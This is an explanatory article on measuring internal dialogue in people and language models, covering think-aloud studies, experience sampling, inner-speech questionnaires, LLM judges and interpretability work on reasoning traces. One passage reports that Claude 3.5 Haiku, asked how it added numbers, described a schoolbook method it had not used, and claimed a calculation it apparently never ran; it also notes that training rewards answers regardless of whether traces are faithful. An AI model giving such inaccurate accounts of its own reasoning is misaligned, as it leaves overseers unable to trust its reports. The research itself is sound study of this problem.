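# Measuring internal reasoning in people and language models

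## What is being measured when reasoning is called an internal dialogue

An internal dialogue is a stretch of reasoning in which different viewpoints question, oppose or answer one another within one person or within the text written by one language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists have asked people to report on their own thinking since the nineteenth century. AI researchers took up the subject much more recently, because many language models now write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and some of it reads like an argument. Researchers in both fields record these exchanges, count the viewpoints in them and test whether the exchanges affect the answer, but they first have to decide what they are counting.

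### Two arguments over arithmetic

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people are inclined to say ten cents, but the right answer is five. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* describes a sample in which 68.1% answered ten cents and 28.3% answered five. A hypothetical person working aloud might say, "Ten cents. No, hang on, then the bat is a dollar ten and that makes a dollar twenty. Five cents."

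In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Partway through training, the model's working included lines such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers".

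A measurement of either episode could target the words, the process (whatever steps in the brain or the computer caused the answer), or the experience (what it was like for the person to think the problem through). People tend to treat these as the same thing because they usually expect them to occur together, but each can occur without the others.

A person who already knew the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle could still speak the same sentences as someone working it out, for the listener's benefit, and the recording would sound no different. This is a realistic worry. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) recorded people talking through trick questions. In about 27% of the recordings from their university sample, the speaker mentioned already knowing at least one of the questions, and one speaker had seen them on TikTok.

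There is direct evidence of the same gap in a language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum (near 92) and the other working out that its last digit must be 5, which combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This did not match the computation they had traced. The likely reason, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do sums without such a guide. The same article describes a harder case, the cosine of a large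 number, where the model's explanation described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had run one.

Processes that run without being put into words are just as easy to find. The model's two addition paths also run when its whole reply is "95". In people the evidence is less direct. Some experiments use base-rate problems, in which a personality sketch suggests that someone belongs to one group but the group sizes make another far more likely. People who go with the sketch are usually wrong, and they rarely mention the conflict. Yet *Biased but in Doubt* found that their confidence was about 10% lower on these problems than on control problems without the conflict, and *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* reports slower answers as well. People therefore seem to detect the conflict even when they don't mention it. This is more doubtful for the bat-and-ball problem.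 *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, which studied the test that includes this problem, found that people who gave the intuitive wrong answer were still fairly confident. In some of its studies, they were as confident as people who correctly answered problems without the conflict.

A person can experience a silent debate between ten cents and five cents, then give an answer that in fact came from memory. Psychologists define inner speech, or silently talking to oneself, by how it seems to the speaker. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, call it "the subjective experience of language" without audible speech. No transcript or brain scan records that experience directly. With a model, researchers can record the words and much of the process that produces them, but neither kind of recording settles whether the model has any experience.

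### Why anyone expected a dialogue

The idea that thought is a conversation is much older than language models. Its main versions would send an observer looking for different things.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first speak with other people, then talk aloud to themselves while they work at something, and finally talk to themselves silently. He was arguing against the behaviourist John B. Watson, who thought inner speech was ordinary speech that had gradually become a whisper and then silent. On Watson's view, a sensitive enough instrument ought to pick up ordinary sentences. Vygotsky expected the language itself to change as it became silent. He thought the grammar would shrink to something like notes, since the thinker already knows the topic, and single words would carry much more private meaning.

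Fernyhough later distinguished two forms of inner speech, as Alderson-Day and Fernyhough explain. Expanded inner speech keeps the turn-taking of a spoken conversation. Condensed inner speech loses most of its wording, and its different perspectives are present at once instead of in turns. He took the condensed form to be the normal one and expected the expanded form under stress or difficulty. Children should therefore talk to themselves more on harder tasks, which research has largely confirmed, and adults should have a back-and-forth with themselves mainly when they are struggling with a problem. One difficulty is that a transcript without turns does not count against the theory, because condensed dialogue would not have any.

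Kim and colleagues trace the same general idea to George Herbert Mead and Mikhail Bakhtin. Mead, an American philosopher, thought that people come to know themselves by adopting other people's attitudes towards them. If so, the voices in someone's reasoning should sound like particular people, such as a parent or teacher, or like people in general. Bakhtin, a Russian literary theorist, found that a single sentence can contain several voices, as when a speaker answers an objection that nobody has raised, so a coder who only counts speakers would miss some voices.

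Marvin Minsky's "Society of Mind" makes a different kind of claim, despite its name. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, explained intelligence as the product of many interacting agents, each far too simple to hold an opinion. Such agents don't need to talk, so an observer should find partial computations running side by side and might find no dialogue in the words at all. The two addition paths look much more like what Minsky described than "Again no luck" does.

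Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to weigh what they say in return. If so, people should reason best against a real opponent, and a person alone should mostly come up with reasons for the answer he already favours. Byrd and colleagues cite a think-aloud study, in which people said whatever came to mind while they did the task, that fits this at least loosely. On the mathematical test, 39% of the tempting wrong answers came after people had reflected on their first response.

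### How a language model comes to write an argument

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, or in symbols

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ).

The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-token reply takes 500 runs.

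In each run the text passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these numbers are its activations. Some components move information from one token's position to another's, and others transform the information at a single position. Researchers can save the activations while the model runs. They can also change them, and when they add a chosen direction to the activations to see how the output changes, they call it steering. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, write the operation as

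ã(t) = a(t) + αv,

where a(t) stands for the activations at step t, v for the direction and α for how hard the researcher pushes.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. The model produces both the trace and the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the trace can help the model reach the answer. But the model can also take intermediate steps that it doesn't write down. When given a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "Austin" without writing "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues found activity inside the model that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model wrote "Sacramento".

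Reasoning models are language models that have gone through an extra stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In the extra stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems that have checkable answers, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that text like the high-scoring attempts becomes more probable. For their Countdown experiment Kim and colleagues followed the reward design of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese reasoning model:

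reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format.

The format term checks only that the working and the answer stand between the right markers. A correct answer in this format earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1. Over 250 training steps, the small model went from solving almost none of the puzzles to about 58%. At step 40 it was still listing combinations mechanically, and by step 120 it was writing "we" and "Again no luck".

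The researchers did not reward that conversational tone or truthful description. A trace that misdescribes how the model reached its answer still earns the full reward if the answer is right, so the training gives no particular reason to trust the trace as a report.

### Reliability, validity and the missing record

A measure is reliable to the degree that repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. That is already hard to achieve with recorded speech. In their first study, Byrd and colleagues had two students and the first author listen to the recordings and judge two things: whether a participant reconsidered a first answer, and whether the participant voiced a reason for or against any answer. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement raters would reach by luck:

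κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. The average kappa was 0.59 for reconsidering and 0.43 for giving a reason. If chance agreement were 50%, raters would agree on about 80% and 72% of cases, respectively. Even trained raters listening to the audio disagree fairly often about whether someone has given a reason.

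Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure, and a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. Many questionnaires about inner speech are acceptably reliable, yet Alderson-Day and Fernyhough note that scores on one can correlate only weakly with scores on another. Either some of the questionnaires are not very valid or they measure different parts of something complicated, and the correlations alone cannot show which.

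The same caution applies to an LLM judge, a language model that codes text in place of a human rater. Kim and colleagues had two such judges count questions, shifts of viewpoint, conflicts and reconciliations in reasoning traces. The judges agreed closely with each other, averaging .855 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For each of the four features, the main judge agreed less closely with a human rater than with the other judge, with values from .634 to .864. Those values are respectable, but two language models may well share a mistake, in which case their agreement with each other is weak evidence of validity.

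The best way to check a measure's validity is to compare its results with an independent record of what it is meant to measure. Kim and colleagues did this for part of their method. They took 1,196 conversations from a collection of public debates, removed the speakers' names, merged each conversation into a single block of text and asked the judge how many people were talking. The judge's counts correlated well with the true numbers (rank correlation 0.86). It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

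This is a sensible test, and it shows that the judge can tell apart speakers who really are different people. But every debate had at least two participants, so the test cannot show whether the judge also finds extra speakers in text from a single source. Reasoning traces also lack the list of speakers that came with the debates.

There is usually no independent record of a person's thought, so nobody can compare what the bat-and-ball solver said with the moment she first thought "ten cents". Psychologists have to rely on indirect signs such as hesitation, confidence, or the errors people make when a second task interferes. With a language model, researchers can keep a full record of every number it computes, but they cannot interpret most of it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they studied a simplified stand-in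 for the model and then checked their findings by intervening on the original.

### Several processes, or several voices

A judge may find two perspectives in a reasoning trace. A perspective here is a distinguishable viewpoint, which need not belong to a separate agent. The finding could mean that two processes ran, each working towards a different answer, and that the text records their competition. It could also mean that one process wrote both perspectives, as a novelist writes both sides of a quarrel.

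For people, dual-process theories offer a well-developed version of the several-processes reading. *Slower is not always better* describes these theories as separating fast, intuitive thinking ("Type 1") from slower, effortful analysis ("Type 2"). On this account, Type 1 would produce "ten cents" and Type 2 would produce "no, hang on". But the invented speaker, who starts wrong and corrects herself, is not typical of people who answer correctly. Byrd and colleagues cite one study in which 67% of the people who got a reflection test question right after deliberating had already got it right under time pressure or mental load. In the think-aloud study mentioned earlier, 77% of correct responses on the mathematical test began with the correct answer. There may still be two processes at work, but people often reach the correct answer without correcting themselves aloud.

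For a language model, the natural starting point is to read the dialogue as the work of one writer, because the same network computes every token in a single stream, whichever voice the token seems to belong to. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a follow-up to the "society of thought" study by Kim's group, itself observes that reasoning models "produce a single conversation". Voices are also easy to add without adding models. In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make single models write their reasoning as a dialogue between roles.

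One study that started from QwQ-32B, among other models, describes its ordinary traces as monologue and treats its repeated "Wait..." as a fault that breaks up the reasoning. Kim and colleagues studied the same model and found its traces full of conversation. They treat "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of a conflict of perspectives. Much of the apparent disagreement is about what counts as a voice.

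Several processes can produce a single stream of text, as the addition example shows. The most direct way to test for this is to intervene. If the objecting voice is a separate process, suppressing it should remove the objections and leave the proposals mostly unchanged. If one process writes both, interfering with one voice should also affect the other. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this with arithmetic. In a text where the model had to work out a year of publication, they replaced the part that handles "6 plus 9" with the part for "9 plus 9", and the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998. The last digit changed as expected and the rest of the year did not, which shows that the two are handled by separable processes, although neither process resembles a voice.

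Timing would also help show whether the voices in the text come from separate processes. A separate process should show some activity before its turn, and the activity inside the model should shift when the text changes voice. Herrmann and colleagues looked for a similar match between activity and text. They extracted eight directions in the activations, for roles such as planner, solver and verifier, and tracked them through the reasoning of four models. The directions overlapped heavily. By their measure, the eight amounted to between 1.85 and 3.74 independent directions, depending on the model, and solver and verifier were close together. They then ranked the roles by activation and compared the ranking with labels on the text. The ranking beat random guessing, though barely in one model, and it beat a baseline that favours the most common labels in only two of the four models.

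This is only weak evidence against eight separate reasoners. The researchers chose the roles in advance and derived the directions from instructions such as "Respond like a strategic planner", and those directions may not correspond to whatever the model uses when it plans. They also state that "polylogue", their term for the pattern, does not imply discrete agents or voices.

Experimenters cannot switch off the objecting voice in a person's head, but they can come close by disrupting inner speech, for instance by having people repeat the days of the week while they work. A tapping task controls for plain distraction. If only the speech task hurts performance, inner speech was probably contributing, but the result would not show how many processes produced it. The slower, less confident answers on base-rate problems do not show this either, since a single process would presumably also slow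 down on a hard question.

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one computational mind simulating such a discussion. They add that the distinction becomes unclear if, as some theories hold, individual minds grow out of conversation. Those theories may be right about where minds come from, but researchers can still use the intervention test to check whether removing the objector leaves the proposer intact. The answer may well be a matter of degree.

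## Collecting a record of thinking from a person

In the early 1900s, psychologists at the University of Würzburg gave people small mental tasks and asked them to describe what had gone through their minds. Karl Marbe had them lift two weights and say which was heavier. Karl Bühler read out hard questions and aphorisms, waited for a yes or no, and then asked people to describe everything they had experienced before answering. His participants, several of them professional psychologists, reported that they sometimes knew what they had been thinking but had thought it without words or pictures.

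Wilhelm Wundt, who ran the leading laboratory of the day at Leipzig, rejected this. He trusted introspection only for simple events that an experimenter could repeat at will and an observer could expect, such as a tone. Bühler's questions surprised the observer, and repeating one would not reproduce the first attempt because the observer would remember the answer. Wundt also argued that nobody can think hard about a question while watching himself do it. Edward Titchener, a former student of Wundt's who taught at Cornell, ran similar tasks with his own observers. They reported faint images and bodily sensations where the Würzburg observers had found none.

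More introspection could not settle the dispute. Titchener could say that an observer who reported no image had overlooked it, and the Würzburg group could say that an observer who reported one had been trained to look for images, or that the image accompanied the thought but was not the thought itself. Each laboratory trained its own observers, and neither had a second record to check them against. Behaviourists took the stalemate as a reason to give up on introspection. In an influential 1923 attack, quoted in *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), Karl Lashley accepted introspection for "the preliminary survey" and left the rest to objective measurement.

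Psychologists who still wanted to know what people were thinking had to find ways of asking that reduced the effect of theory and forgetting on the answers. They now mostly choose among four methods.

| Procedure | Typical instruction | What the researcher gets | Cost | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Say everything that goes through your mind as you work | A recording of one task, in order | Transcribing and coding | People fall silent, and quick steps go by unspoken |
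| Retrospective report | Tell me all you remember thinking just now | A shorter account of a finished task | An interview after the task | People forget, then fill the gaps with something plausible |
| Random sampling | At the beep, note what was in your experience just before it | Scattered moments from ordinary life | Days of sampling, sometimes with long interviews | Few moments per person, and interviewers may shape the account |
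| Questionnaire | Rate how often this happens to you | A score | A few minutes | People answer from their general picture of themselves |

The choice of method depends mostly on the question. A researcher who wants to know how someone got from "ten cents" to "five cents" needs the steps in order, which think-aloud can provide. If talking would interfere, the person can report the steps straight afterwards instead. Sampling works much better than either method for finding out how often people argue with themselves in daily life. Only a questionnaire is cheap enough to give to a thousand people.

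### What a person is in a position to report

Ericsson and Simon treated speech during a task as behaviour that needs explaining, like a reaction time, and gave the speaker no special authority about her own mind. A person could easily say that she used subgoals without having used any. If she immediately names a particular subgoal that fits the problem and the other evidence, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers the subgoal. For the same reason, experimenters ask people to state their solution to a problem, not just raise a hand when they have one.

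According to the theory, anything a person says about her thinking must come from short-term or long-term memory. Short-term memory holds whatever she is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. Long-term memory holds vastly more, but storing each new item there takes roughly eight to ten seconds, and she has to retrieve it before she can report it. When she thinks aloud, she reports part of what is in short-term memory at that moment.

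A transcript should leave out steps that don't pass through short-term memory. Most adults who add 3 and 4 recall the 7 directly, so they have no intermediate step to report. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 has to hold several intermediate results in memory, including the carried 3 and the product 315, and could mention any of them. Recognising a familiar object may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no intermediate trace in short-term memory. Practice has a similar effect, because an automatic skill no longer passes its intermediate results through short-term memory. An expert may therefore say less than a beginner about the same problem, and a step's absence from the transcript is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

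Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much work lies between the thought and the words.

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person just says it.
- At Level 2, she has to put something into words first, such as a mental picture. This takes some time and effort, so she may skip it when the task gets demanding, but it should not change what she attends to.
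- At Level 3, she has to select, infer or explain. A driver who must call out every hazard has to check each thing he notices against the instruction. A person who must explain her choice has to find a reason.

Asking a person to explain her thinking can change it, because the reasons may not have been in her short-term memory. To give them, she has to bring in information she would otherwise have ignored, which changes the task. She might start looking for the option she can best defend instead of the best one. This is a serious problem for research on internal dialogue, because a request for reasons encourages the same weighing of arguments for and against that the researcher hopes to observe. On this theory, asking her to "say whatever comes to mind" leaves her thinking roughly as it was, but asking her to "tell me why you are doing that" does not.

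Charles Fernyhough argues that most inner speech is condensed, with its viewpoints present together. If he is right, even following the first instruction and saying it aloud is Level 2 at best. A speaker can voice only one viewpoint at a time, so some of the turn-taking in a transcript may come from speaking aloud rather than from the inner speech itself.

Retrospective reports depend heavily on when the question is asked. Straight after a short task, some of what the person attended to is still in short-term memory, which helps her retrieve the rest. After fifty similar trials, she has trouble telling one from another. Many experimenters make this worse by asking, "How did you do these tasks?" A person could answer by recalling a method she used, generalising from one or two trials she remembers, redoing a problem in her head, or drawing on what she knows about how one should do such problems.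 The answer doesn't show which she did. Ericsson and Simon attributed the inaccurate self-reports that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had documented in 1977 largely to questions of this sort.

The wording of a question also affects how strong the evidence is. A person who answers yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" gives weaker evidence than one who replies "X" when asked which subgoals she used. The strongest evidence comes from someone who mentions X without any hint that the experimenter is interested in subgoals.

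### Whether talking changes the thinking

In 1980, the claim that plain thinking aloud is harmless rested on a handful of experiments. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested it on a much larger scale in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooling 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to compare people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the same task in silence. Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and corresponds to less than a tenth of one per cent of the variation in scores. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. All of the reporting procedures tended to slow people down.

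This fits the theory well, although Ericsson was testing his own prediction. An average near zero could also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2009) began with 30 younger and 31 older adults and found that thinking aloud improved the older group's scores on a short form of Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Other experimenters have found that talking can hurt performance on face recognition and on insight problems, whose solutions tend to come suddenly.

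Accuracy is also a rather blunt test, because people could reach the same score by a different route when they talk. Researchers can look for this by checking whether talking makes some problems harder and others easier, but that takes more participants than most think-aloud studies have had. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 700 participants, of whom 640 thought aloud and 60 were not asked to speak.

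Both groups played the Game of 24, a version of Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target of 24. On the same problems, the control group solved 53% and the think-aloud group 49%, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .067). Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to an average of 118. The same problems tended to be hard for both groups. Solve rates correlated at .79 between the groups, compared with .83 between random halves of the think-aloud group. This correlation is more reassuring than the comparison of overall solve rates. With only 60 people in the control group, it remains quite possible that thinking aloud lowers the solve rate by a few percentage points.

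### Thinking aloud with 640 people

Think-aloud became less common in cognitive science largely because coding the transcripts by hand is laborious. Classic studies often had only one participant or a few. Wurgaft and colleagues ran their think-aloud sessions online and used language models for most of the coding.

Participants were asked in writing to try to say out loud everything that went through their minds. They practised on two easy problems, then had up to three minutes for each of the ten main problems. Software checked every 20 seconds whether they were speaking and prompted them if they had gone quiet. After each problem they rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts. They took a median of 34 minutes and earned $6.35, plus ten cents for each problem solved.

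Even with all this prompting, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings (nearly one in five) contained nothing relevant to the task. After further exclusions, 4,947 recordings from 541 people remained. The excluded recordings are unlikely to be a random sample, since people who find it hard to talk while they work may also think differently.

A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model turned each transcript into a graph, in which each node is the set of numbers still available and each edge is an operation the player considered. A player with 3, 4, 6 and 8 who says "four times six" moves to a node with 3, 8 and 24. When a player works backwards ("Can I make 12?"), the graph records a subgoal. A program checked each graph for impossible steps and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times.

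To measure agreement, two of the authors coded 50 randomly chosen recordings by hand. They compared graphs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, divided by a measure of the graphs' size:

d = edits / [max(|V₁|, |V₂|) + max(|E₁|, |E₂|)].

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of nodes and edges in each graph, and identical graphs score 0. The researchers tried seven language models and describe their agreement with humans as moderate. All seven agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other (p < .002 for each), though for the best three, the distributions of model-human and human-human agreement overlapped substantially. The human coders averaged 8 hours and 15 minutes for their 50 recordings. At that rate, the full set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that made the fewest errors, coded the full set in under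 two hours for $74.

Coding by language models is inexpensive, but the lower agreement can affect a finding. In Claude's coding, people who set one subgoal solved 65% of problems, compared with 53% for people who set none. In the other two leading models' codings, the subgoal patterns were weaker or not statistically significant. Those models made more errors, so Claude's version may well be right, but a researcher who had used only one of the others might have reported no subgoal pattern. The finding about division looks more reliable. People solved 20% of the problems that required division and 59% of the rest, and 47% of those who failed a division problem had never tried dividing.

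This coding would be a poor tool for finding an internal dialogue. Wurgaft and colleagues give "There has to be some multiplication here" as an example of a remark the graph cannot represent. It would also miss an objection such as "no, that's far too big." The graph might show that the player abandoned an approach, but it would leave out the objection that led them to reject it. Raters who listen for reasons and second thoughts, as Byrd and colleagues' raters did, keep that material but disagree more about what they heard.

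A more recent study, *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), tested whether uncoded transcripts help to explain what people do. It used data from 72 people who talked through choices between gambles. A language model proposed small programs that might reproduce each person's choices, working either from the choices alone or from the choices plus the transcript. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices held back from the language model. With the transcript, the best program fitted better for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = .001).

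Testing against held-back choices makes this a useful but modest check on validity, since the transcript did not help for about two people in five. Xie and colleagues put more weight on the finding that adding the transcript changed the class of the best program for 69.4% of participants, often to one that works out a value for each gamble before comparing them. They do not report how often two separate searches using only the choices would have found programs from different classes, so it is hard to say how much of the shift came from what people said.

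### A beep at a random moment

Thinking aloud requires a task, but Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, wanted to know what is in people's minds when they haven't been given one. In the 1970s he began developing a method now called Descriptive Experience Sampling.

A participant wears an earpiece that beeps at random about six times a day as she goes about her usual activities. At each beep, she jots down what was in her experience in the last moment before it. Within 24 hours, interviewers spend about an hour discussing the notes with her. They open with something like "What, if anything, was in your experience at the moment of the beep?" and avoid "What were you thinking?", which would suggest that she ought to have been thinking. They steer her away from generalities such as "I'm always talking to myself" and treat "I guess" or "I suppose" as a sign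 that she may be guessing. Afterwards, they write a description of each moment and code it for features such as inner speech. They discard the first day as practice and repeat the process for several more days. At this rate, six days yield at most 30 usable moments from about six hours of interviews.

People are often wrong about what their inner experience contains. *What goes on in the resting-state?* describes a woman, called Jane, who estimated before sampling that words filled 90 or 95% of her inner experience. Even counting hints of words, the interviewers found them in only 14% of her everyday samples and 25% of those taken in a brain scanner. In one sample, she was wondering whether it is possible to do two things at once, 100%. She was specific about the "100%" but reported no words or other symbols.

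Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking, and it is very close to what Bühler's observers described. In *The phenomena of inner experience*, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) sampled ten random moments from each of 30 participants and counted five common phenomena: unsymbolized thinking, inner speech, inner seeing, feelings and sensory awareness (attention to a sensation for its own sake). Each occurred in roughly a quarter of moments or more, and a single moment could include several. In their review of inner speech research, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that this method finds inner speech in around 20 to 25% of moments.

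People differ widely in how often their samples include inner speech. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* gives a range of 0 to 75% of samples among young adults, and *Response*, a defence of Hurlburt's method, gives a range of near zero to nearly 100%. With ten samples per person, some of this variation is luck. Someone whose true rate was 26% would have about a one-in-20 chance of showing no inner speech in the ten samples, but only about a one-in-200 chance of showing it in seven or more, so luck cannot easily explain the high end of the range.

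In *Pristine Inner Experience*, 16 students read stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway while the beeper ran, and only about 3% of samples included an inner voice narrating the text. This result challenges many theorists' assumption that such a voice accompanies silent reading.

The psychologist Henry Schlinger questions the low figures, suggesting that people who report little inner speech may simply never have learned to label it. Titchener could have made much the same objection to the Würzburg observers' reports. A beeper doesn't supply a second record to check such reports against, but it does shorten the delay before people answer and tie the question to one moment. The interviews also give people some practice in answering it. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* acknowledges that the beep and the need to respond disturb the experience being measured.

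Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, object to the interviews because the data coded for each moment are the interviewers' interpretation of a recollection up to a day old. They also think the open questions miss details. People who had watched videos of car accidents rarely mentioned a dry road unprompted, but were almost always right when asked directly whether it was wet or dry.

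This seems to be a real weakness, and it conflicts with Ericsson and Simon's advice. If someone doesn't mention an experience after an open question, that is poor evidence that it didn't happen, though an unprompted mention is good evidence that it did. Asking directly will reveal more of what people omit but also produce more false positives. Hurlburt accepts omissions to avoid false positives, so his method may somewhat underestimate how often inner speech occurs.

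### Scoring dialogue with a questionnaire

The Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire includes direct questions about inner dialogue. Its original version has 18 items, which people rate from 1 ("Certainly does not apply to me") to 6 ("Certainly applies to me"). Four items make up the dialogic scale, and the researcher adds up their ratings to get a score from 4 to 24. One of the four is "I talk back and forward to myself in my mind about things." Another is about "asking myself questions and then answering them".

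Alderson-Day, Mitrenga and colleagues (2018) revised an earlier questionnaire on inner speech in *The varieties of inner speech questionnaire*. They tested 35 items on 1,472 people, most of them recruited through a newspaper's blog posts about reading, and kept 26. People now rate how often they have each experience, from "Never" (1) to "All the time" (7). The dialogic scale gained a fifth item, which describes verbal thinking as more like a monologue than a conversation and is reverse-scored. Totals on this scale can run from 5 to 35. In a second sample of 377 students, the average total was 21.45, and individual totals ranged from 8 to 33.

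The usual check on such a scale is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items rise and fall together:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × (1 − Σsᵢ² / s²).

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of item i across people, and s² is the variance of the total score. The revised dialogic scale had an alpha of .87 in the first sample and .79 in the second. For the original version, *Talking matters* reports .72 on a related statistic, omega. *The Sensory and Perceptual Scaffolding of Absorption, Inner Speech, and Self* found alphas from .55 to .90 across the original's four scales. The dialogic items are near-paraphrases of one another, which tends to raise alpha even if they don't measure the right thing.

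It is not obvious what the dialogic items measure, but a high score probably indicates a conversational style of thinking, which is broader than an internal dialogue between opposing views. None of the items asks about disagreement, so someone who asks herself where she left the keys and answers "the kitchen" could truthfully score high. Alderson-Day and colleagues say that English-speaking users have typically taken the items to cover conversations with another person as well as with oneself, and that a Spanish version needed an extra dialogic factor.

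Questionnaires also produce much higher figures for inner speech than the beeper does. Two other scales give 67% and 68% for young adults, and Hurlburt's group concludes that questionnaires inflate the frequency. Brinthaupt and colleagues reply that the scores don't measure shares of time. One of the scales, the Self-Talk Scale, measures how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, which they compare to asking how often people carry umbrellas when it rains. This is a fair point about the scale, but they are less convincing when they say that random beeps must underestimate self-talk because particular events trigger it. Random beeps catch those events in proportion to how often they occur, as an estimate of overall frequency requires.

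A fairer comparison would ask the same people similar questions in both ways. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) did this in *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* with 51 students, who filled in the original questionnaire and then used a phone app that alerted them twice a day for two weeks. At each alert, they rated statements such as "I was having a back and forth conversation in my head". They answered 63% of the alerts on average.

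On the dialogic scale, the questionnaire average was 17.5 out of 24, while the phone ratings, scaled to the same range, averaged 12.9. The lower phone average is not very surprising, since even people who often converse with themselves are not doing so at every beep. The weak relationship between people's scores on the two measures is more troubling. They correlated at only .30, which did not meet the study's threshold for significance, whereas the correlation for condensed inner speech was .69. The phone version used a single item, which makes it noisy, so .30 probably understates the true relationship. But dialogic questionnaire scores were steady, correlating at .81 among the 36 students who took the questionnaire again after two weeks, even though they predicted rather little of what people reported when the phone went off.

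## Checking a person's report against what drove the answer

When a person's questionnaire score disagrees with what she reports at the beep, a researcher can't tell from those two records which is right, since both come from her. Checking a report requires evidence about her thinking that she did not supply. Researchers usually get it by controlling one possible cause of a choice. They include a detail for some people, selected at random, and leave it out for the others, without pointing it out. If the two groups choose differently, the detail affected their choices. The researchers then ask people why they chose as they did and check whether they mention the detail. AI researchers now test language models in much the same way, by planting hints in the questions.

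This comparison shows what influenced the group, but usually not which individuals it influenced. Suppose a share p₀ of people give some answer without the detail and a larger share p₁ give it with the detail. If the detail never puts anyone off the answer, then among the people who saw it and gave the answer, the share who did so because of it is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The others would have given the same answer anyway, so they are right not to mention the detail.

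### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

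In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

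By the formula above, about half of the cued students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the cue, so some of those explanations may have been correct. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. To allow for students who would have given the same answer anyway, they divided the number who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced, for each of the eight answers. The students' reports look much more like guesses than memories, because the results ranged from 0, where nobody reported an influence, to 244%, where more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

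Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices mainly by judging what would plausibly cause them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have asked himself why anyone enjoys parties. He will often be right, because common theories about behaviour are often right. But if this is how he got his answer, a stranger who knows the same theories should be able to explain his enjoyment just as accurately.

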